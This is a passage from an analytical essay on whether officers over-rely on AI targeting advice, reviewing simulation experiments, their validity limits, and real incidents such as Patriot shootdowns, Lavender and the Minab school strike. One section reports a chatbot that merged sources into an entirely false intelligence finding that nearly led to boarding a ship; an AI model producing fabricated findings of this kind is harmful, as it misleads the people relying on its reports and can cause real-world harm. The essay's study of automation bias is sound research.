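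A study testing the connection in officers need not be large. About 40 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.425, provided that each made enough decisions to give a stable measure of reliance. The war-college survey had more than twice that number. If a survey of that size included an identification task with advice the researchers knew was wrong, it could show whether the officers who say they distrust AI are the ones who reject its mistakes.

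## Tests of whether students and pretend stakes change the result

Critics of the simulated-strike experiments object that students aren't officers, that nobody dies and that participants may do what they think the researchers want. Researchers can test each objection by changing the feature it criticizes and checking whether the result changes. Hardly anyone has done this in a military task with AI advice, and most of the evidence comes from other fields.

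An experiment that uses volunteers instead of officers can misestimate how often officers defer to AI advice but still correctly identify what makes them defer. Suppose volunteers follow wrong advice in 60 per cent of cases when the footage is blurred and 20 per cent when it is clear. If officers would follow it in 30 and 10 per cent of cases, the experiment's rates are twice the true ones, but it correctly shows that blurring increases deference. An army could still use that result to decide where better cameras are worth the money. If officers would defer more when the footage is clear, the experiment also gets the direction of the effect wrong, and an army that bought better cameras because of it would lead officers to follow wrong advice more often.

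### Experts doing their own work

Studies of explainable AI, which gives users reasons for its recommendations, have had conflicting results on whether those users show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain the conflicting results by looking at who took part in the studies and what they did.

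Their count needs some care. They write that nine studies found automation bias and four did not, but their list of nine includes one study twice. When they sort the studies by type, they arrive at ten with bias, two of which were not on the list. Their sorted version gives:

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judging matters they had no stake in or knowledge of | 5 | 0 |
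| Experts doing a task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts doing a task like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

If the type of study made no difference, all four studies without bias would be in the bottom row only about 3 per cent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Ziadeh and Knoche looked for an explanation after seeing the results. They suggest that people with no reason to care about a task don't bother to review the AI's recommendations. But experts are also better at their own work than non-experts are, so they should follow advice less often even if everyone tries equally hard. In most of the studies that found bias, participants also had to make predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which are harder than judgments about the present.

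An officer reviewing strike nominations is an expert doing his own work, so the survey suggests that he would follow wrong advice less often than students and online volunteers do. The West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, fit this pattern. But Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that searching through images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Late in a long shift, an officer may lose some of the advantage of his expertise.

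### Elites and the public

Joshua Kertzer compared political elites with the public on a larger scale in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected experiments that researchers had run on both groups, with elites including politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, researchers randomly changed part of a scenario and measured how much the change affected people's decisions. Kertzer then tested whether the size of the effect differed between elites and the public. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of 162 comparisons, or 19 after he corrected for the number of tests.

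Kertzer's finding that elites and the public respond similarly to changes in a scenario bears more on the direction of effects than on rates, because it concerns what changes people's responses and by how much. It seems to support surveying the public to study officers' decisions. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the result survived many checks but had a serious weakness. Few of the changes had a detectable effect on either group, and two groups that both ignore a change will look alike. Only 28 changes significantly affected the public, and 12 of those (43 per cent) had a significantly different effect on elites. Of the 30 that significantly affected elites, 19 (63 per cent) had a different effect on the public.

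The higher percentages probably exaggerate the gap. An estimate that reaches significance in a small sample often does so partly by luck, so the same treatment will tend to look weaker in the other group even if both groups react identically. Kertzer's original percentage probably understates the gap, because the studies were small. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has an 11 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With that much power, only about 18 of the 162 gaps would have reached significance even if all of them were real, and 39 did. The low share of significant gaps therefore can't show that elites and the public react alike.

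Kertzer also compared elite and public opinions on foreign policy. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 once he adjusted for demographic differences. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many gaps to "basic compositional differences" and not to expertise. The comparison between cadets and civilians has a similar problem, because the cadets were mostly male and all attended an American academy.

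However, two groups' responses can be highly correlated even when the groups behave differently. If civilians followed wrong advice in 60, 40 and 20 per cent of cases in three conditions and officers in 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the correlation would be perfect even though officers deferred half as often. Target identification, unlike holding foreign-policy opinions, is also a skill that people can practise, for example by learning to tell a rocket launcher from a truck.

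### What police simulations found

Research on police shootings offers a closer parallel, because its participants decide whether to shoot and some have trained to make that decision. In the usual task, a picture of a man appears against a background such as a car park, and the participant presses one button to shoot if he is armed and another if he is not. About 20 studies, most with college students, found that participants were faster and more accurate at shooting an armed man when he was Black than when he was white, and at sparing an unarmed man when he was white than when he was Black.

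*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 Denver police officers, civilians from the communities they served, and officers from elsewhere in the country on 100 trials of this task. The officers were faster and more accurate than the civilians. Both groups showed racial bias in their speed, but only the civilians needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one.

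Predictions of the officers' behaviour based on the student studies would therefore have been right about hesitation but wrong about mistaken shootings. The researchers think that training leaves the stereotype in place but helps people override it before they decide. They trained a group of college students to test this explanation, and the results supported it. The West Point study did not include a comparable step.

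Practice during an experiment may also change the result. Correll and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Plant and Peruche in which police officers made racially biased errors in their first 80 trials but showed no significant bias in the next 80. The drone-strike experiments had 12 trials and the aircraft experiments 10, so participants were still beginners when they finished. More practice might have taught them when to ignore the advice, at least in the aircraft task, where they could see the evidence.

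Pressing a button is also very different from firing a gun. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, argue that the button task reveals little about what officers do in the field. They tested 80 officers from Spokane, Washington, using life-size videos of actors playing suspects. According to The Washington Times (2016), the officers wore their duty uniforms and carried real handguns that fired lasers. The officers took about 200 milliseconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, the reverse of the usual result with buttons. Washington State University's *This study found race matters in police shootings* reports that all three of the team's simulator studies found a difference in the same direction.

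The reversal affects trained officers as well as students. *The World Is Not Black and White*, a later study by Sadler, Correll and colleagues, used the button task and again found anti-Black bias in the response times of both college-aged participants and police. So replacing students with professionals may not correct the direction of the measured bias if the task stays artificial.

It is less clear that the realistic task gives the true answer. The James team attributes the officers' hesitation to fear of the legal and social consequences of shooting a Black suspect. *Impossibility of a "Reverse Racism" Effect*, a 2017 rejoinder, disputes the study. The journal has since published a corrigendum to James and colleagues, so exact figures need to be checked against it. An officer in a university laboratory also knows that researchers are watching, and in the United States in 2016 he could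 probably guess that they were studying racial bias. Washington State University's *WSU ‘deadly force’ lab finds racial disparities in shootings* reports that participants in an earlier simulator study were more likely to feel threatened in scenarios with Black people but still took longer to shoot them. They may have been controlling a bias as they would on the street, or only because researchers were watching.

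A realistic experiment on AI targeting would have the same difficulty. Officers in a mock command post would know that someone is recording whether they simply approve the targets the software recommends, and they may check more carefully than they would on ordinary duty.

### Real and imagined harm

Two experiments compared what people do to a living creature with what they say they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets showed participants two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. A shock would hit the five unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one. No mouse received a shock, but participants didn't know that. Of those who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who only imagined the situation said they would. People's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict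 what they did to the mice.

In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues let participants keep up to £20 by allowing another person to receive electric shocks. People were much more willing to do this for real money than in a hypothetical version of the choice. The gap narrowed when the researchers described the imagined situation in more detail. This supports using slideshows and pictures in the drone-strike experiments, since a vivid story seems to bring hypothetical choices closer to real ones.

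In both experiments, people were more willing to cause real harm than imagined harm. If the same is true of strikes, simulations overstate people's reluctance to kill. The reasons seem to differ, though, since causing harm spared more animals than it hurt in one experiment and earned participants money in the other. An electric shock is also far milder than a missile. Neither experiment gave participants any advice, so neither directly tests whether real stakes make people defer to a machine.

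Real stakes could plausibly make people rely on the software either less or more. An officer who knows that a family may be in the building has a strong reason to look at the footage again, which makes her more accurate, so she should overrule the software more often. But fear can also narrow her attention and make it harder to think, which would make her less accurate and give her more reason to rely on the software.

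Blame complicates this further, because an officer who wants to avoid it may follow advice that she thinks is wrong. Suppose she disagrees with the software and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she is right. She expects 10 units of blame if she wrongly overrules it, but only 5 if she wrongly follows it, because she can point to the recommendation. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overruling and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for following, so following is safer for her career even though she thinks it is more likely to be the wrong decision.

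If an officer's superiors treated an unchecked approval as negligence, she might be punished more for wrongly following the software than for wrongly overruling it, and she would then overrule it even when she thought it was probably right. The effect of real stakes therefore depends partly on how blame is assigned, which varies between armies. Students earning course credit face neither penalty. An experiment could add one by telling participants that they will have to justify their mistakes to a panel, and varying whether the panel is harsher on people who followed the AI or on people who overruled it.

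### Payment and feedback

Money is the easiest stake to add. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn for doing well. Most often, payment made no difference to average performance. It helped mainly in tasks where extra effort improves the result, such as memory tasks, and sometimes it made performance worse. The drone-strike task was a memory task, so paying for correct answers might have helped participants remember the symbols better and given them less reason to defer to the AI.

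In a Wharton School study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested payment together with AI advice. They gave 1,372 people seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

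In the first of three experiments, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent.

The third experiment, with 450 online participants, tested payment. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. Their accuracy in the two experiments was:

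| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no payment or feedback | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Online, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Online, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

(The figure of 51 per cent is an average that assumes the chatbot was right on half of the questions.)

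People without payment or feedback did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. On their own they were right less than half the time, so even this chatbot was more reliable than they were. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of its answers "cognitive surrender", but acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be rational. These participants could easily have done better by checking the answers, since anyone can test the 10-cent answer by adding up the prices. The drone-strike participants had no way to check the robot.

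The 80 per cent figure also overstates the harm, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. If the people who opened the chatbot would otherwise have been as accurate as those without one, they lost about 60 per cent of their correct answers by using it. That is close to the estimate for the drone-strike students, who gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers when the robot disagreed.

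With payment and feedback, people who opened the chatbot rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 20 per cent. But payment and feedback also made people much better at the questions without help, and someone who knows the right answer will reject a wrong one. The rise therefore does not by itself show that real stakes make people more sceptical of advice. Comparing each group with its own unaided accuracy removes much of the effect of that improvement. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 42.4 to 30.7 per cent among the unpaid and from 64.2 to 45.5 per cent among the paid, so both groups lost between 27 and 30 per cent of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The difference between those losses is uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction, so payment and feedback might still have given some protection.

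This experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both. Feedback could well account for most of the improvement, since a person who learns that her first two answers were wrong will realise that the questions are traps and that the chatbot can't be trusted. Officers usually have the motivation the money was meant to create, but they may never learn who was in the building, so the combined result probably overstates how well they would do.

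### A 30-second limit

The second Wharton experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each question and the others as long as they liked. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but it did not make people follow wrong advice more often. When participants opened the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time under the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. They followed its right answers less often under the limit (67.4 against 80.3 per cent), perhaps partly because the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong.

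Gupta (2026) gives a much more alarming figure in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, writing that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" that users would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure comes from a pooled analysis of all three experiments, which gave an odds ratio of 3.19. The 95 per cent interval, from 1.03 to 9.88, is wide enough to include almost no effect.

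The odds ratio is also easy to misread, because it compares people who followed the wrong answer with people who rejected it and then answered correctly. The published percentages imply roughly these shares of the cases in which someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong:

| | No time limit, payment or feedback | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
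| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | 6% | 14% |

The odds tripled mainly because hurried people who rejected the advice could no longer work out the right answer. The share who followed the advice barely changed. An officer who must label a vehicle hostile or civilian can't reject a wrong label and still choose a wrong one, because only the right label is left. Applying the tripling to targeting would therefore require a new experiment.

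The experiment may also hide the effect of haste, because consulting a chatbot takes time. People under the time limit opened it slightly less often (on 50 per cent of questions, against 54 per cent without the limit). A label on a targeting screen, however, appears automatically, and ignoring it takes more effort than reading it. In the simulation of Tomahawk strike planning, where the help was built into the tool, planners used the automation more when short of time.

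### Whether the adviser invites compliance

A participant in the drone-strike experiments hears a robot introduce itself, gives an answer, hears the robot disagree and then answers again. She may reasonably infer from this elaborate setup that the researchers want her to listen to the robot. Being asked the same question twice also hints that her first answer was wrong, as it does in a classroom. If she changes her answer for these reasons, the change is a demand effect and reveals little about her trust in AI.

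The quiet box was almost as persuasive as the talking robots, so politeness towards the robot can't be the main explanation. Compliance with the researchers could still be the main explanation, because participants with the quiet box also had to answer twice.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson tested how much participants' guesses about a study's purpose affect its results. They repeated five well-known kinds of political science experiment with more than 12,000 people online, and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. Knowing this didn't change the results. Even participants who were offered money for answers that confirmed the hypothesis did not consistently give them. Most people seem either unwilling or unable to produce the result a researcher wants.

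This is reassuring about online surveys, but only partly about the drone strikes. Participants in a survey experiment usually see one version of a scenario and would have to guess how people responded to the others, whereas drone-strike participants see the whole comparison, because the robot sometimes agrees with them and sometimes disagrees, and they can comply by changing their answers. The students in the first experiment also had much less privacy than people filling in a form at home, because they sat in a laboratory and half of them faced a life-sized robot.

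Professionals might instead shift their answers towards independence from the AI, as some of the West Point cadets may have done. Demand effects could therefore make students look more deferential than they are and officers more sceptical than they are, exaggerating the difference between the two groups.

Researchers could easily check for compliance. Besides repeating the question without advice on some trials, they could include an adviser that says it is guessing. If people switch in 20 per cent of disagreements with the guesser and 65 per cent with the ordinary adviser, then at most 45 of those 65 points can be due to their beliefs about the adviser's ability. Following Mummolo and Peterson, researchers could also tell half of the participants that they expect people to resist the AI and the other half that they expect people to follow it. If the two groups behaved the same way, compliance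 with the researchers would be an unlikely explanation for the results.

### The case for artificial experiments

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, argues that critics complain too readily about artificial settings, because many experiments are not meant to estimate what happens in the world. Some test whether a theory's prediction holds, and others show that something can happen. One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could cling to a wire figure that gave milk or a cloth figure that gave none, and preferred the cloth one. Wild monkeys never face that choice, but the result was a serious problem for the theory that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them.

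Mook's defence applies to some of the conclusions drawn from the drone-strike experiments. The experiments refute the belief that a person who takes a decision seriously will always notice when an adviser is useless, even though the participants were students and the robot was a prop. They are also well suited to testing the theory that people defer when they are unsure, because an experimenter can make people unsure on purpose. Holbrook and colleagues make much the same defence when they say that their task was never meant to resemble real threat detection.

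Mook's defence doesn't extend to rates. Few people involved in military policy believe that human approval catches every error, so they learn little from evidence that it can fail. They need to know how often it fails, with which officers and which software, and they can't learn that from a figure of 58 or 67 per cent in an artificial task. Mook's argument also doesn't guarantee that a cause found in the laboratory works the same way elsewhere. In the police research, a more realistic task appears to have reversed the result.

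### How each limit probably biases the results

The middle column gives the likely error from using a typical experiment with students or online volunteers to estimate how often officers follow wrong advice.

| Limit | Likely direction of error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants doing an unfamiliar task | Rate too high | Moderate. Cadets and experts doing their own work defer less, but the comparisons mix skill, motivation and type of task |
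| Few trials and little practice | Rate probably too high | Weak. One police study found that bias faded with practice, and it involved no advice |
| Imagined harm | Reluctance to strike probably overstated. Effect on deference unknown | Weak. The two experiments used electric shocks and no advice |
| No blame for mistakes | Either way, depending on whom the military blames | Very weak. It rests on reasoning alone |
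| No payment or feedback | Rate too high for officers who learn their results, perhaps about right for those who don't | Moderate for the two combined, weak for either alone |
| No time limit | Unclear. Haste lowered accuracy but did not clearly increase deference | Moderate for lay people using a chatbot, weak for targeting displays |
| Unrealistic setting | Either way, and it may reverse what seems to cause deference | Weak. The police results conflict, and critics dispute the realistic studies |
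| Students trying to please the researchers | Rate too high | Weak. Online surveys show little sign of it, but nobody has tested it with a robot adviser |

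## What real operations show about deference to machines

Cases from war involve trained officers, working software and people who die when a decision is wrong, all of which the experiments lack. However, they are much less well documented than the experiments. Investigators can often establish that wrong or misread information came before a mistaken attack, but it is much harder to show that anyone deferred to a machine.

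### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

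This resembles the error of commission in the experiments, since the software was wrong and the crew acted on its label. But the crew had little to check the label against, and a real missile might have killed them while they waited. By the rule for unequal harms, firing could have been reasonable even if the label was fairly unlikely to be right.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a weaker example of deference. The software misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be ready, but nobody gave an order to fire, and the system launched by itself because it was in automatic mode. If this account is right, nobody accepted a recommendation, and the human error was leaving the system in automatic mode.

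The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi missile attacks. If the software had mistaken even 1 flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 8 false alarms alongside 9 real missiles, and a "missile" label would have been right only about half the time. The Board's comparison doesn't show how often crews saw a false label and held fire.

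### What the Vincennes's system showed

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The incident is the usual example of a crew disregarding correct information from a machine. But the Navy's official investigation, led that year by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

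Fogarty found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft's movements correctly. The aircraft was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight, but the crew had to identify it themselves. One operator reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft near the airport. Others in the control room then called the aircraft an F-14 fighter and said it was descending towards the ship. Fogarty thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the incident.

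The crew of the Vincennes misread or misreported correct data during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, and he was relying mostly on what his crew told him. Because the crew did not overrule a correct recommendation, the incident is a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim that officers approved an AI's targets in seconds concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The claim comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which was based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the investigation's claim that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", although the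 system made errors up to 10 per cent of the time.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to them, the army checked a sample by hand, found the system about 90 per cent accurate and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons for each choice. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Checking a target's sex can't show whether the software was wrong to mark a particular man, however long the officer takes.

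The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If that is accurate, there was no machine recommendation to approve without scrutiny. The Washington Post's December 2024 reporting does not fully match either the army's account or Abraham's. It described a rule that human-derived intelligence had to corroborate Lavender's predictions, which Abraham's sources had not emphasised. But a soldier told the newspaper that the army loosened the rule when the war began and that some soldiers ignored it.

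The dispute is partly about what the rules required and partly about what people did, and both sides could be accurately describing different units. No outsider can tell how common the 20-second review was. Even if it was common, it may reveal little about the officers' trust, because an officer whose army has told him to accept a list is following a policy when he approves it quickly. This could also reconcile the reported quick approvals with Shereshevsky's experiment, in which Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes proposed by software. They may have preferred human intelligence but had little chance to act on that preference in the war.

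### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the cause is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They describe an accumulation of small failures, including reliance on AI.

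The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that had no link to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, and even they might have raised questions if someone had looked carefully.

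The site went into Palantir's Maven Smart System with its old military classification and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 data sources, helps staff plan strikes, and cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. It is unclear from the officials' account how much the software's own ranking contributed to the choice of the school.

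Their clearest claim about deference is that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told the newspaper that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract terms.

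If the officials are right, these staff over-trusted Maven, and failing to recheck a target because no warning appeared would be an error of omission. But it is unclear why the staff had this expectation, and the officials do not say that the people who handled the Minab site shared it.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who instead blame the analysts who compile target lists. They say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list, and that AI would have been less likely to overlook the school. They also say that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but this describes usual practice and is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

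That account, from March, is compatible with the one the investigators gave in September. People had left the wrong classification in the database, and others may later have trusted software to catch it. A third account, which is harder to reconcile with these, comes from three sources in a CNN report of 7 July, relayed by Libnanews (2026). They said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that information on targets was badly out of date, and had approved strikes including the one on the school. Those commanders would have ignored a machine's warning rather than deferring to it. Both mistakes could have occurred, with commanders dismissing one system's warnings while their staff waited for another system to raise them.

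None of this shows that an AI chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point and quotes Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that humans kept final authority over what to attack. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data suggesting that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. That figure has little bearing on Minab, where the mistake was an outdated record about a fixed building.

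Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Staff who expect Maven to find stale data will now be partly right, but they may also check less themselves, as people tend to with reliable aids. The feature can only find inconsistencies in data it can reach, so it would still miss a note in an unconnected system.

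### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

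Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) gives the number of CNN's sources behind each claim. Four said that the military had made plans to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a further source said that aircraft were in the air. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes all of this to four sources, which overstates the support for the claims about boarding and aircraft. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error and the use of AI.

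Keating calls the analyst's behaviour a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the mistake. The analyst might have accepted the answer without checking it, or checked it against other sources and still been misled. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that CNN could not establish what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

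The officials who received the report apparently did not know that AI had helped to write it, whereas participants in every experiment covered so far knew when advice came from a machine. Any trust the officials had was in a colleague and a familiar format. The second use of AI had removed the signs that might have made a reader cautious. Telling officers to be sceptical of AI would not help them with a document that looks like ordinary human work.

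Human review also worked in this case, though late, because people stopped the operation. Mistakes caught this way normally stay inside the military, and this one became public only because several people told CNN.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

To calculate a rate of over-reliance, researchers need to know how many wrong recommendations officers saw and how many of those they approved. Researchers can learn of one wrong approval from a disaster, but not how many wrong recommendations officers saw in total.

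Suppose two armies each carry out 1,000 strikes in a day, and each hits one school by mistake. In the first army, software nominated 1,049 targets, of which 50 were wrong, and officers rejected 49 of those. They followed 2 per cent of the wrong advice. In the second, software nominated 1,000 targets, of which one was wrong, and officers approved them all without looking. They followed 100 per cent of the wrong advice. The two armies look the same from outside, because the rejected nominations that would distinguish them leave no strike site for journalists to investigate.

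The number of correct approvals is also missing. Without it, an officer's 99 per cent approval rate could reflect carelessness or software that is right 99 per cent of the time. Reports of civilian deaths also could not reveal algorithm aversion in an army that rejected hundreds of valid targets.

Even the number of decisions that involved AI is often secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the American military still classifies how many strikes Maven's algorithms have aided since it first used them in Iraq and Syria in 2017. The paper also describes a 2019 case that Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* first made public. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers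 on their way home. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding what the vehicle meant. Nothing public shows whether the commander took the detection as a sign of hostility or had other reasons to attack. Shabibi's analysis found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That finding bears on whether the technology makes war safer for civilians, but harm can also change because of more strikes or looser rules, so changes in harm can't show the effect of deference alone.

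The Minab investigation is no more open. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections. By 22 November the Pentagon had still not named a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. People who leak from an unfinished inquiry also choose what to share, and may want to direct blame towards or away from software.

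Hindsight distorts how people read the public evidence. The play markings at Minab look decisive to anyone who knows that the building was a school. A reviewer working through more than 1,000 sites may have seen many new walls and entrances, most of which may have meant nothing. To judge whether missing the school was negligent, investigators would need to know how often similar changes appeared at sites that were still military. Hindsight matters less in judging a failure to use recent imagery, because reviewers could have known beforehand that old pictures go out of date. UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

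Experimenters can run a task with and without AI advice, but researchers studying the first day of a war also can't tell what would have happened without the AI. The Minab site was in the database long before Maven processed it, so an older, slower procedure might have produced the same strike, though it might also have given someone time to notice the school.

### What the experiments leave out

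The participant in a typical experiment works alone, has no quota to meet and receives advice from one source, whereas real targeting is the work of a team. American doctrine gives roles to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and each of them may reasonably assume that someone else has checked the facts. If three reviewers each catch half of all errors independently, only 1 error in 8 gets past all of them. But if all three rely on the same outdated record, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second and third reviews may add almost nothing.

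A team can also lose its most sceptical members. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved them in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. The cuts were a staffing decision, so an experiment on individual trust could not have predicted their effect.

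Rank matters because the people who set the pace of targeting usually don't check the targets themselves. Before the war with Iran, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Abraham's Israeli sources described similar pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Under such pressure, analysts are expected to approve sites and have to justify the delay to a senior officer if they question one. Approval rates could therefore rise even if nobody trusted the software more.

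The effect of tempo is easy to exaggerate. An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes that one person makes every decision in turn and that no work on the targets began before the war. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each target. The 20 seconds in the Lavender account is better evidence of haste because it comes from someone who said he reviewed targets himself, although it is only one person's estimate.

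The same essay describes a "triage trap", in which software filters the options a commander sees. The Air Force's planning tools could do this by ranking thousands of plans. Experiments that present one target at a time can't capture this filtering.

The most serious omission from these experiments may be stale data. Experimenters usually give participants current evidence and have the adviser make a wrong recommendation. At Minab the evidence was out of date, so a reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with the official database would have found that they agreed. Checking a recommendation helps only if the reviewer uses a source independent of the data behind it.

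### Records that would allow measurement

A military could measure over-reliance in its own operations if it kept the right records. Targeting software could log much of this automatically:

| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including those that officers rejected | The missing denominator |
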